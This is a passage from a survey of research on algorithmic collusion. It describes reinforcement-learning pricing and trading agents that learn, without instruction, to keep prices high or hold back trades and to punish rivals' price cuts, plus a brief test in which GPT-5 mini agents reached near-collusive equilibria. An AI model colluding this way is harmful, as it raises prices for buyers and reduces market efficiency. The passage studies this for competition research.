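The price cuts also follow changes other than undercutting. In one session that Calvano and colleagues mapped completely, the sellers responded to every pair of prices other than the usual one by charging low prices before returning to higher ones, even when a seller had raised its price. This is consistent with a threat, since Abreu's schemes also punish every departure. But it could equally be how these tables handle any unfamiliar situation, and later researchers have used further tests to challenge the view that the low prices are punishment.

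### Taking turns, and prices that sellers cannot see

Real pricing programs rarely update at the same time. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2020) therefore had two Q-learners take turns, each keeping its price until its next move. The products are identical and cost nothing to make. The cheaper seller serves all buyers, and total sales are 1 minus its price, so the monopoly price is 0.5. Each seller bases its choice only on its rival's current price, so with seven possible prices, its table has 49 cells.

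In 1,000 runs of 500,000 rounds each, 667 ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, 241 of them at the monopoly price. Klein forced a price cut in those 241 runs. It set off a downward spiral that cost the seller more than it had gained, and then the price recovered. The average price recovered gradually, but this was misleading. In each individual run the price jumped straight back to 0.5, and the jumps came at different times. (Calvano and colleagues checked their own result for this problem by looking at the spread of prices across sessions.)

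With 25 possible prices, almost no run ended in an equilibrium, although the outcome was mostly stable with fewer prices. The sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price and the decline began again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, and it resembles prices in some petrol markets. The same seller made the costly jump every time, and the other profited by undercutting it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but this relied on one seller continuing to make the jump when it could have earned more with a different rule.

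Sellers may also be unable to observe what their rivals do. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) placed Q-learners in a version of Green and Porter's market, where a low price might come from a rival departing from collusion or from weak demand. The learners still colluded. Whichever the cause, low prices triggered price wars that were harsh at first and then faded. This matches Green and Porter's theory.

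### How long the learning takes

With learning settings in the middle of the range, the simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take 97 years at one round an hour, or 24 years at one every 15 minutes. Rounds can only be shortened so far, because buyers need time to respond before a seller can tell what a price has earned.

The sellers earn more than competitive profits long before they settle, but only a little more at first. A firm could also train its program in a simulation before using it, but the program would then face a rival it hadn't trained with. Calvano and colleagues tested this by rematching, or pairing a trained seller with a partner from a different training run. With exploration switched off, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in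 less than a tenth of the original learning time. Most of what a seller has learned is therefore specific to its partner, although prior training still shortens the next round of learning.

A different algorithm can also save time. A Q-table treats 1.66 and 1.70 as unrelated actions, so the seller learns nothing about one price from a result at the other. Frick (2026) used soft actor-critic in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. Like the trading agent of Tsaknaki and colleagues, this algorithm has an actor network and a critic network. It can choose any price in a range, and each experience also changes its estimates for nearby prices. It learns where to explore more, and maximises average profit without a discount factor.

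Frick ran 100 pairs of sellers in the standard market for 50,000 rounds, or almost six years at one round an hour. He then switched off learning and forced each seller in turn to make the one-round price cut that was most profitable in the short run. In 36 percent of these tests, the cut did not raise the seller's overall profit. In those tests, the rival typically responded with one round of low prices, and prices then recovered gradually. The 36 percent is a share of tests, two per pair, although Frick's summary gives it as a share of simulations.

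This collusion is much weaker than in the Q-learning experiment. The average profit gain was about 30 percent, ranging from 10 to 60, whereas two sellers choosing prices at random would have a profit gain of about 40 percent. The share of unprofitable cuts also did not grow steadily with training. It was 41 percent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level, and 29 percent after 30,000. A cut near the competitive price can fail because there is little to gain from it, so the 36 percent is informative only together with the evidence of price wars. The profitable cuts usually gained only hundredths of a percent.

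Frick also mentions that proximal policy optimisation, another common deep-learning method, reached profit gains above 80 percent in around 5,000 rounds, or seven months at one round an hour. It was the fastest method to reach high prices in these experiments, and it involved no punishment. Its sellers charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so a rival could undercut them without retaliation.

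### Would a firm choose such a program?

In all these experiments, the researchers gave both sellers the same learning method. A real firm can choose its software, and might prefer a program that exploits a slow or trusting learner. Frick discusses an argument by Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel that adopting a Q-learner may not be an equilibrium if rivals can exploit it while it is still learning. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) accepts that many colluding programs can be exploited, but argues that slightly more complex ones, which model their rivals' behaviour directly, can overcome this problem.

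Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied the choice as a game of its own. They first trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in the way Calvano and colleagues had. They then sorted the 1,000 resulting pricing rules by what each earned with its training partner and against an opponent designed to exploit it:

- Colluding rules did well with their partner but badly against the exploiter.
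- Robust colluding rules did well against both.
- Less colluding rules earned little with their partner.

A firm chooses from ten options, each of which pairs one of these types, or an untrained table of random entries, with a learning rate that determines how quickly the program adapts. The program then competes against one from a different training run for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues simulated the match-ups and looked for equilibria.

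When both firms had a unit cost of 1, in one equilibrium both chose colluding rules that adapt quickly, and the profit gain was about 70 percent. In another, the firms randomised over three options, and the profit gain was about 50 percent. High prices can therefore arise within months even when firms choose freely among these programs. Prices were lower when both firms had a unit cost of 0.8, which makes undercutting more attractive, and when the programs started with pessimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn.

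With costs of 1 and 0.8, collusion did not persist. The low-cost firm chose less collusive rules, nearly always with the slowest learning rate, and the other firm mainly chose robust ones. Luo and colleagues contrast this with the 76 percent profit gain that Calvano and colleagues found with an even larger cost difference, and conclude that rational choice suppresses collusion between unequal firms. But besides lacking this choice, the pairs in the earlier experiment had learned together for hundreds of thousands of rounds, while the programs in Luo and colleagues' experiment had not trained together and had 10,000 rounds to adapt. The comparison within Luo and colleagues' study is more reliable, because only the costs changed.

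The results also depend on which options the firms can choose from. Programs trained with the upper confidence bound algorithm colluded more strongly with one another than Q-learners did. But an untrained Q-learner with a high learning rate was a best reply to most of them, so a firm would have had reason to switch. In a smaller test using the language model GPT-5 mini, with four possible prices and 50 rounds, two of the six combinations of instructions and past experience formed equilibria close to full collusion. Luo and colleagues assume that training is free and takes place in an exact copy of the market, and that each firm knows its rival's cost. These assumptions make it easier to choose a suitable program than it would be in practice.

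### Choosing to learn slowly

A firm may want its pricing program to learn slowly. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), two firms choose only how fast their programs learn. Each program charges a high price with some probability and steadily adjusts that probability in whichever direction raises its current profit. It stores no past prices and cannot punish a rival. The low price earns a program more whatever the other charges, so both programs end up charging it at any learning speed, but the firms care about the profits they earn before then.

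One example uses these profits:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Charge high | 8 | −3 |
| Charge low | 9 | −1 |

A program gains more by switching to the low price when its rival's price is low (a gain of 2) than when it is high (a gain of 1). A program that switches quickly makes its rival's program switch faster too, which ends the profitable period sooner.

Suppose both programs start out charging the high price 90 percent of the time, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 1 per unit of time. If the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm's best learning rate is about 0.91. When both firms choose freely, they settle on about 0.48. In the model, prices then take about 2.5 units of time to become fully competitive. Because the firms give the period after that only 8 percent of the total weight, the guarantee of eventual competition reduces their discounted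 profits only a little. More patient firms choose proportionally slower programs.

The result reverses if cutting the price gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one. Faster learning is then always more profitable, and both firms choose the highest speed available. In the standard market, when firms can choose only the competitive or monopoly price, a cut gains 0.03 against a high-priced rival and 0.105 against a low-priced one. Slow learning can be more profitable in this kind of market, though the theorem also sets conditions on profits and starting prices.

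Askenazi-Golan and colleagues start the programs at high prices, so their model explains why such prices might last but not how they arise. In their model, the firm that sets the learning rate also makes the decision. By contrast, the sellers simulated by Calvano and colleagues started from random prices and reached high ones.

### From simulated sellers to real ones

These experiments show that sellers can learn to charge high prices when they are rewarded only for profit. The sellers were not told to cooperate and sent no messages, and the result appeared with several learning methods and in several kinds of market. In a simulation, researchers can also read a seller's complete pricing rule or replay the same market with one price changed, which is impossible with a human manager.

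The simulations cannot show how often real firms' pricing agents would learn to collude. Calvano and colleagues added most complications one at a time, but a real market may have several sellers, unequal costs, shifting demand and new entrants all at once. In their tests, random entry and exit reduced collusion the most. Fewer than a tenth of those sessions reached an equilibrium, and price cuts were often profitable.

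The simulations also left out lasting changes in a single firm's costs or demand. A seller that sees only prices cannot tell whether a rival lowered its price because its costs fell or because it was undercutting. If the seller started a price war after every cut, it would give up profit needlessly, but if it never did, rivals could easily exploit it.

The choice of program matters at least as much as the market. Klein considers it unlikely that any firm sets prices with Q-learning alone, because it needs a lot of costly experimentation and adapts poorly to change. Some commercial pricing software does learn from experience, but firms rarely disclose how it works, so it is hard to know which of these simulated sellers, if any, it resembles.

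## Tests of whether the sellers punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues observed price wars after a forced price cut. These could be the punishment that keeps prices high, or they could be a by-product of how the sellers' tables respond to anything unusual.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the most detailed tests of these two possibilities. In the standard market with 15 prices, they co-trained 1,024 pairs of sellers, meaning the two sellers in each pair learned by playing against each other. They then switched off learning and exploration, so each seller's table became a fixed rule.

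### Price wars after a price rise

The original result held up. After one seller was forced to cut its price for one round, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by an average of 0.30. In 98 percent of pairs, both sellers later returned to their old prices. The cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs. On average, the seller that cut its price gained 0.035 in that round and lost 0.208 afterwards.

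Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own price to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as they did after a cut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after price rises. There is little need to deter a rise, because a seller that alone raises its price from 1.78 to 1.925 earns 0.26 instead of 0.32 under the demand formula, while its rival gains. Epivent and Lambin also found that sellers can settle on outcomes worse for them than competition and punish deviations from those outcomes, so the price wars do not always protect high profits.

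In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply that textbook trigger strategies, including Friedman's, also punish price rises. But they admit it is puzzling that programs would learn such a rule by trial and error. The price wars after rises therefore do not rule out a reward-punishment scheme, but they make the price war after a cut much weaker evidence for one.

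### All paths lead back to the same prices

Once learning is off, the two sellers' last prices determine their next ones. Since there are only 225 possible pairs of prices, every sequence eventually settles at one pair or repeats a cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed the sequence from every possible starting point. In 89 percent of the pairs of sellers, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices. Calvano and colleagues reported 92 percent for their own sessions. In such pairs of sellers, prices return to their old level after a cut because they would return after any disturbance.

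Prices often recover from a cut even without training. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers, prices returned exactly to their previous level in 70 percent of trials, after an average of 14 rounds. With trained pairs, they did so in 99 percent of trials, after about 5 rounds.

Sellers can punish price cuts even if prices end up at the same level from every starting point. For example, in a market with one high and one low price, both sellers might follow a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. Each charges the high price if both charged the same price in the last round, and the low price otherwise. After a cut, both charge the low price for one round and then return to the high one. Every starting point leads to the high price within two rounds, yet with the standard profits and a discount factor of 0.95, neither seller can gain from any sequence of cuts. Determining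 whether cuts are profitable therefore requires calculating profits, because a map of where prices end up is not enough.

### A rival that would have cooperated

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each of the 2,048 sellers with a scripted rival that used Friedman's strategy. The rival would have kept its price high for as long as the seller did, but 77 percent of the sellers undercut it within four rounds and set off a permanent price war. The sellers' tables were large enough to hold working trigger strategies, since the researchers could write such strategies by hand into tables of the same size.

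They take this to show that the sellers have no working model of their opponent. But the test may be too strict. A seller's rule depends only on the last two prices and cannot represent what kind of rival it faces. If the scripted rival starts at a price other than the one the seller settled on in training, even a real trigger strategy would treat that price as a departure and respond with a cut. The test does establish that a rival's offer to collude is not enough for the sellers to maintain collusion.

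### New partners

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, rematched sellers with learning switched off. They used the standard demand formula with 20 prices and unit costs from 1 to 1.7, and raised product quality along with costs so that the profits from competition and monopoly stayed the same. Sellers that had trained together had average profit gains of 70 to 87 percent. When they paired sellers from training runs that differed only in their random numbers, profits fell to the competitive level on average and did not recover. When the new rival also had a different cost from the old one, the profit gain fell by an average of 72 percent.

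Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar result in 2,000 random pairings with 15 prices. The collusion index dropped from 0.67 to 0.13, and 7 percent of the new pairs charged less than the competitive price.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, in which training fits a rule so closely to one partner that it fails with others. They show two pairs that settled on the same high price but responded very differently to a cut. Sellers from two such pairs have no common way to reach the price they both settled on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this and found that sellers from pairs with the same final price did no better together than the rest, with an index of 0.14.

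That result depends on where the new pair starts. Two sellers that each learned to charge 1.78 after a round in which both charged 1.78 would keep doing so if they began there. But the researchers averaged over all 225 starting points, and from most of the others the two rules evidently do not lead back to that price. Rematching thus tests whether sellers can reach the high price with a new partner, not whether retaliation deters cuts within the original pair. Two sellers with effective trigger strategies built around different prices would also end up in a price war when rematched.

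Sellers carry almost no collusion into a new market when their tables are frozen, but they can rebuild it if they keep learning. The sellers that Calvano and colleagues rematched regained most of their lost profit. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw profits recover when they let the tables update, even without exploration. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that this recovery takes tens of thousands of rounds at live prices, and at one round an hour, every 10,000 rounds take more than a year.

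### Sellers that see only their own price

Eschenbaum and colleagues then made collusion survive rematching by giving the sellers less information. Each seller could see only its own last price, so its rule had 20 states instead of 400 and much less room to adapt to one partner. The profit gains with new and old partners were now almost the same, although both were high only at the higher cost levels. They conclude that firms could make collusion robust by agreeing on how to design their programs, without agreeing on prices.

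Collusion best survived a change of partner when sellers could not see their rival's price. Those sellers could not retaliate against a price cut, so their collusion involved no threat of retaliation.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) forced one seller to cut its price in a market with sellers of this kind, five possible prices and more similar products. The rival kept its high price, as it had to. The seller that had cut lowered its price further in the following rounds before returning to the old level, which lost it money. Courthoud calls this self-punishment. A one-round cut can therefore be unprofitable because of the seller's own later prices, even if the rival does nothing.

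### The most profitable deviation

The forced-cut test has the same weakness when sellers can see each other's prices. It changes a seller's price for one round and then lets the seller's own rule set prices again, and that rule may respond badly to the situation the cut creates. A test of whether undercutting could be profitable has to let the seller depart from its rule in every later round too.

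With the rival's rule fixed, this is a problem for a single seller. Let s be the last pair of prices, f(s) the price the rival charges next, and π the profit in a round. The most the seller can earn from s onwards is

V(s) = max over p of [ π(p, f(s)) + 0.95 × V(p, f(s)) ].

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved this by dynamic programming. One standard method starts from any guess for the 225 values and reapplies the formula until the values stop changing. The solution accounts for every possible sequence of prices and the rival's response to each.

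The best deviation raised a seller's discounted profit by an average of 17.5 percent, with a median of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 94 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already doing as well as possible, and only one pair contained two such sellers. The main training runs lasted a fixed 2 million rounds with regular restarts, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained each pair until its rules were stable. In five pairs trained their way, the average gain was 10.4 percent. Longer training seems to reduce the gain without eliminating it, though five pairs are too few for a precise figure.

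A one-round price cut can lose money even when a longer deviation is profitable. In a made-up example, both sellers charge 1.78 until one seller cuts its price to 1.66 and the rival responds by charging 1.54. If the first seller then follows its own rule and charges 1.58, both prices return to 1.78. If it charges 1.62 instead, the rival raises its price to 1.85 and keeps it there for as long as the first seller charges 1.62.

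| Round | One-round cut: own price | Rival's price | Profit | Longer plan: own price | Rival's price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 1.78 | 0.350 | 1.66 | 1.78 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 0.246 | 1.62 | 1.54 | 0.239 |
| 3 onwards | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 | 1.62 | 1.85 | 0.383 |

The one-round cut reduces discounted profit by 0.04. The longer plan costs slightly more in round 2 but then earns an extra 0.061 every round, which is worth about 1.05 in total, or 16 percent of what the seller would have earned without deviating. The rival's odd response to 1.62 is a mistake that went uncorrected because the pair never visited that part of the rival's table once both sellers had settled down.

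### Can the sellers also be close to equilibrium?

A gain of 17.5 percent, or even 10.4 percent, seems hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' calculation that sellers gave up an average of 0.2 percent.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the two calculations measure different things. As they read it, the earlier one measures how much a seller could gain by changing one price at its usual position and then following its own rule. Such a calculation would miss the longer plan in the example, because the plan's first step loses money unless the seller also changes what it does next.

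Small one-step gains can also add up. With a discount factor of 0.95, the weights on the current and all future rounds sum to 20, so a plan whose steps gain an average of 0.9 percent of total value gains 17.5 percent overall. Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of 1.8 percent across all 225 states, not just the few that a pair normally visits, which is large enough to allow gains of this size.

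This way of reconciling the two studies is plausible but not certain. Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as the best response to the rival's final rule, which would normally include longer plans. If they calculated it that way, the two studies disagree about how well the sellers perform, probably because the sellers were trained differently.

Courthoud also found profitable deviations from collusion. He took a colluding pair, kept one seller's pricing rule fixed and let the other restart its exploration. The retrained seller found a strategy that earned more than collusion had, both when each seller saw only its own prices and when each saw both sellers' prices. When the rival charged the competitive price in every round, retraining changed nothing. He suggests using this difference as a test for collusion.

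### Why the sellers do not find it

An ordinary Q-learner can find a better strategy through retraining. Courthoud argues that it misses this strategy the first time because the two sellers reduce their exploration at the same time. Early in training, a seller tries many long sequences of prices, but its rival is also choosing mostly at random and has no settled rule to exploit. By the time the rival has one, the seller rarely experiments twice in a row. If it explores in 1 percent of rounds and picks among 15 prices, it tries a given pair of prices in succession about once in 2 million opportunities. Almost all the deviations it tests therefore last one round, and the price war makes those unprofitable.

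According to den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel's *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggest that too little exploration is one cause of what they call seemingly collusive outcomes, and they criticise the use of one-round price cuts as evidence of punishment.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the role of exploration by increasing the number of possible prices while keeping training at 2 million rounds, so the same amount of experience had to cover a much larger table. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. They note that prices stayed above the competitive level even at 200, but this may have little to do with collusion. A table for 200 prices has 8 million cells, so most still hold their starting values after 2 million rounds. If those values were calculated for a rival that prices at random, as in the original experiment,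 the demand formula gives a best price of about 1.58, which corresponds to an index of 0.23. Almost all the pairs also ended up at the same price, as expected if they were still following their starting estimates.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied Q-learners that either had no memory of past prices or maximized only current profit. Their prices fell when they also updated their estimates for untried prices. The threat of a price war could not have kept either kind from cutting prices, so their high prices came from a failure to learn what a cut would earn.

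Calvano and colleagues (2023) call this spurious collusion and distinguish it from genuine collusion, in which sellers keep prices high because they would lose from the rival's response to a cut. They attribute spurious collusion to how the sellers explored. Asker and colleagues set all the initial estimates far too high. Each price a seller tries therefore does worse than estimated, and the seller moves on to another until its estimates match its results. The sellers in the 2020 experiment instead started with neutral estimates and explored at random.

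To compare the two methods, Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2. Without memory, sellers that explored at random almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those with inflated estimates charged substantially more. With memory, the random explorers priced competitively when they gave little weight to the future and earned over 80 percent of the monopoly profit when they gave it enough weight. The sellers with inflated estimates charged high prices even when they gave the future almost no weight. The random explorers punished forced price cuts, but the memoryless or short-sighted sellers with inflated estimates did not.

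This is the strongest evidence that the price wars matter. If sellers that explore at random had overlooked the gain from cutting prices, it is hard to see why they would find it when they put less weight on future profits. The evidence is also consistent with a longer price cut being profitable, because the cuts sellers try last one round, and whether those are profitable depends on how much weight the seller gives to the price war that follows.

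Updating untried prices is also a limited remedy, because a seller needs market information to calculate what it would have earned at another price. Calvano and colleagues point out that Asker and colleagues programmed their sellers to assume that rivals would behave competitively. Genuine collusion still emerged where memory and patience made it possible.

### Two prices, and every possible rule

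With 15 prices there are far too many pairs of rules to examine one by one, so Den Boer and colleagues reduced the standard market to two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price. A rule then specifies what to charge after each of the four possible pairs of prices, which gives 16 rules and 256 pairs of rules. At the standard discount factor, with little exploration, only three of these pairs are equilibria: both sellers always charge the competitive price, both use Friedman's strategy, or both use win-stay, lose-shift.

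In 1,000 training runs, 41 percent of seller pairs ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 percent Friedman's strategy, and 3.6 percent permanently low prices. The other 53 percent were not in equilibrium. Yet across all runs, both sellers charged the high price in about 75 percent of rounds, so in at least 30 percent of rounds, both charged it without an equilibrium threat of punishment to support it.

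Den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of rules that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. Sellers A and B both charge the low price after a round in which A charged low and B charged high, and the high price otherwise. If A cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. A gains 0.030 and then loses 0.109, which looks like punishment. But if B cuts its price, A does not react, so B can undercut in every round and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338. Forcing each seller in turn to cut would reveal the problem with this pair, but not with a pair for which only longer deviations are profitable.

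Still, more than 40 percent of the runs ended with a real reward-punishment scheme. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) likewise finds that Q-learners in a simplified market learn to punish price cuts, and that the most successful ones use win-stay, lose-shift. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which the strategies of Q-learners match Friedman's. These programs can therefore learn to punish price cuts, at least in small markets where they can try every situation many times.

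### Profits that come too late

Den Boer and colleagues have a separate objection that would apply even if the final rules were perfect. With a discount factor of 0.95, all profits after the first 165 rounds make up less than 0.1 percent of the total that the seller is trying to maximise. The seller chooses at random in all but about one of those 165 rounds. Collusion arrives hundreds of thousands of rounds later, when it adds practically nothing to that total.

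Sellers earn more than the competitive profit in the early rounds because most of the 15 prices they can choose from lie above the competitive level. Two sellers choosing at random from these prices earn an average of 0.280 a round, against 0.223 under competition. If the list were centred on the competitive price, they would earn only 0.172.

The objection is strong against the claim that these programs serve the objective they were given, but weaker as a forecast of what firms would want. If a round lasts an hour, a discount factor of 0.95 values profit a day later at only 29 percent of the same profit now, and no real firm is that impatient. A more patient firm would care about the later gains. But den Boer and colleagues found that in the two-price market, raising the discount factor towards 1 eventually made collusive equilibria disappear, because the estimates then had to rise too far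 before exploration ended.

The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the experiments make both firms run the same program with the same settings from the same moment, although a simple alternative earns more. It argues that such close coordination would itself seem to require an explicit agreement.

### Which explanation fits

When memoryless or short-sighted sellers explore more or update their estimates for untried prices, their high prices largely disappear. This evidence favours spontaneous coupling or a similar failure to learn as the explanation for those prices.

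Retaliation only partly explains the original sellers' behavior. It makes a one-round cut unprofitable, as the theory of price wars requires, and the sellers compete when they have no memory or little concern for the future. But it does not deter the most profitable deviation, which the sellers never discover. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare the outcome to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players' beliefs are wrong only about situations that never arise in play. They suggest that coupling produces this outcome. However, coupling cannot fully explain it, because coupling does not require memory, and these sellers priced almost competitively without memory.

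The threat explanation fully fits the win-stay, lose-shift pairs in the two-price market, but it is the weakest fit for sellers that see only their own prices, since the rival never responds to a cut. None of the tests gives much support to the explanation that the sellers' experiments coincide, because the sellers explore independently at random. Nor do they give much support to the theory of a learner facing a fixed rival, because both sellers were learning throughout.

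### What deep learners might change

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their conclusions to Q-learning with a table. A neural network estimates the value of unfamiliar prices from nearby ones, so it should have fewer of the arbitrary estimates that make a rival exploitable. Two networks trained separately might respond to a cut in more similar ways, so a change of partner would do less damage. But estimating from nearby prices could also help a seller find profitable deviations. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which more sophisticated programs moved towards competitive prices.

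The existing evidence does not show which of these possibilities is correct. One-round price cuts were unprofitable much less often for Frick's soft actor-critic sellers than for the Q-learners. Pairs with higher profits were somewhat more likely to pass the test (correlation 0.20). Frick did not search for the best deviation lasting more than one round, and left rematching to future work.

Both tests are possible with neural networks. Exact dynamic programming over 225 states no longer works when prices can take any value, but a researcher can freeze one seller and retrain the other against it, as Courthoud did. Running both tests is important because a seller can pass one and fail the other. For example, some of Frick's sellers price high whatever their rival charges. Two of these from different training runs would probably keep their prices high together, yet either could profit by undercutting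 the other.

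## Simulated traders that learned not to compete

Traders who share private information face much the same choice as competing sellers. Suppose two traders know that a contract is worth more than its price. Each can profit by buying it, but every purchase raises the price, which reduces the other's profit and reveals part of what they both know. If both limit their buying, the price reveals less and buying stays more profitable, but if only one does, the other gains at its expense.

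Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learners would learn to hold back.

### A market with informed traders

Their market extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each round the participants trade a new contract, which expires at the end of the round. Its value varies around an average of 1 dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. There are four kinds of participant:

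- Informed speculators, two in the main experiments, know the value and choose how much to buy or sell.
- Noise traders buy or sell a random amount for reasons unrelated to the value.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the value. They sell ξ contracts for every dollar by which the price exceeds 1, and buy in the same way when it is below 1.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them. It sets the price to limit both its own inventory and the gap between price and value.

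The main experiments use ξ = 500. The insensitive investors then absorb nearly all the orders, and the price is very close to

1 + (speculators' orders + noise traders' orders)/500.

In this case the market maker barely uses its own forecast of the value, so prices are inefficient. As ξ approaches zero, the price approaches the best forecast anyone could make from the orders, as in Kyle's model.

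Suppose the contract is worth 2 dollars and noise traders don't trade. The model's formulas give the following outcomes. The middle column shows the equal orders that would produce a profit gain of 0.75. Informativeness is the variance of the speculators' orders relative to the variance of the noise orders. Liquidity is higher when the market maker has to absorb less of each extra noise order.

| | Competition | Profit gain of 0.75 | Cartel |
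|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts each speculator buys | 167 | 146 | 125 |
| Price (dollars) | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| Profit of each speculator | 55.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 |
| Gap between price and value | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Informativeness (competition = 100) | 100 | 77 | 56 |
| Liquidity (competition = 100) | 100 | 70 | 50 |

A speculator can gain by abandoning the cartel outcome, just as a seller can gain by abandoning the monopoly price in the pricing game. If one speculator buys 171 contracts, the most the experiment allows, while the other buys 125, the first earns 69.8 and the second 51.0.

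But speculators have less to gain from collusion here. A cartel earns only 12.5 percent more than competing speculators, whereas monopoly profit in the standard pricing market is 51 percent above the competitive level. A profit gain of 0.75 therefore means about 9 percent more profit for the speculators. The effect on prices is larger, with the gap between price and value 25 percent wider.

Each speculator observes the value of the current contract and the price and value of the last one. Its table has 46,500 cells, one for each combination of 31 price levels, 10 current values, 10 previous values and 15 order sizes. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and continued until the speculators' preferred orders had not changed for a million rounds. This took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

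### Price triggers when noise is low

In the low-noise experiment, the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 0.1 contracts, while the speculators trade more than a hundred on average. The last price therefore shows almost exactly how much the speculators traded in total. Their average profit gain was about 0.75, but it dropped to zero when Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the state. Removing the price also made the table smaller and easier to learn, as with the memoryless sellers of Calvano and colleagues, but the size of the drop suggests that the speculators depended on seeing the price.

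Dou and colleagues then forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for one round. It earned more in that round and its rival earned less. In the next round, both traded equally aggressively and earned less than usual.

They also disturbed the price by adding to the noise traders' orders, without making either speculator deviate. An addition of 0.25 percent of a speculator's usual order had no effect on average. Additions of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all caused about the same burst of heavy trading, which was much weaker a round later. This is how a price-trigger strategy works, with traders responding to any price beyond a threshold, whoever caused it, as in Green and Porter's price wars. However, rounding could explain the lack of response to the smallest addition, because the speculators see only 31 price levels and cannot react to a change that leaves the price at the same level.

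The explanation that Dou and colleagues give for how the triggers arise has three stages:

1. While both speculators explore at random, large orders earn more on average, so both come to prefer them after any price.
2. As exploration fades, both place large orders round after round. Prices move far from 1, profits are low, and the estimated value of being in this situation falls.
3. After a moderate price, a large order now looks worse because it leads back to that situation. The estimate for a small order has hardly changed since the exploration stage, so it eventually becomes the higher of the two. Both speculators switch to small orders, find them profitable, and continue.

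Large orders remain the preferred response to an extreme price and act as the punishment. The third stage relies on an out-of-date estimate, much like Banchio and Mantegazza's spontaneous coupling, but it produces a rule that reacts to prices.

Dou and colleagues call the outcome an approximate equilibrium because they found no profitable local deviation in numerical tests. Such tests can miss longer deviations like those Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in the pricing game.

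### One unlucky loss

When noise is high, a speculator can infer little from the price about what the other speculator did. Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers cannot support collusion in this case, even among perfectly rational traders. Their simulated speculators still earned more than the competitive profit. The proposed reason is a bias in how Q-learning responds to luck.

Take the contract worth 2 dollars again, and suppose the other speculator always buys 125. Buying 125 as well earns 62.5 on average, and buying 167 earns 69.4. Let the learner's estimates be exactly right at first, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on future rounds. It buys 167, but in the same round noise traders happen to buy 300. The price rises to 2.18 and the learner loses 30.6. Its new estimate for the large order is

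0.9 × 69.4 + 0.1 × (−30.6) = 59.4.

The estimate for the large order is now 59.4, which is below 62.5, so the learner switches to the small order. Exploration is over, so it no longer tries the large order and the estimate doesn't change.

Good luck has no such lasting effect. If noise traders had sold 300 instead, the estimate would have risen to 79.4. The learner would have kept buying 167, and later results would have brought the estimate back towards 69.4.

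Bad luck can also drive the learner from the small order back to the large one, so a single loss may not settle its choice. But the learner switches only when its estimate for the current order falls below its estimate for the other, so each estimate it leaves behind is lower than the last. Switching stops when the abandoned order's estimate is so low that ordinary bad luck no longer brings the current order's estimate down to it. If noise is high enough, the learner settles more easily on the small order, because luck affects that order less. Every 100 contracts that noise traders buy cost the small order 25 dollars and the large order 33.

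The experiments with a noise level of 100 contracts fit this account. When one speculator was forced to trade aggressively, the other did not react. Changing the discount factor made almost no difference, whereas at low noise more patient speculators colluded more. The profit gain also rose with the learning rate, from about 0.1 at the lowest rate to about 0.9 at higher ones, as expected if single results have too much influence. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call the use of price triggers collusion through "artificial intelligence".

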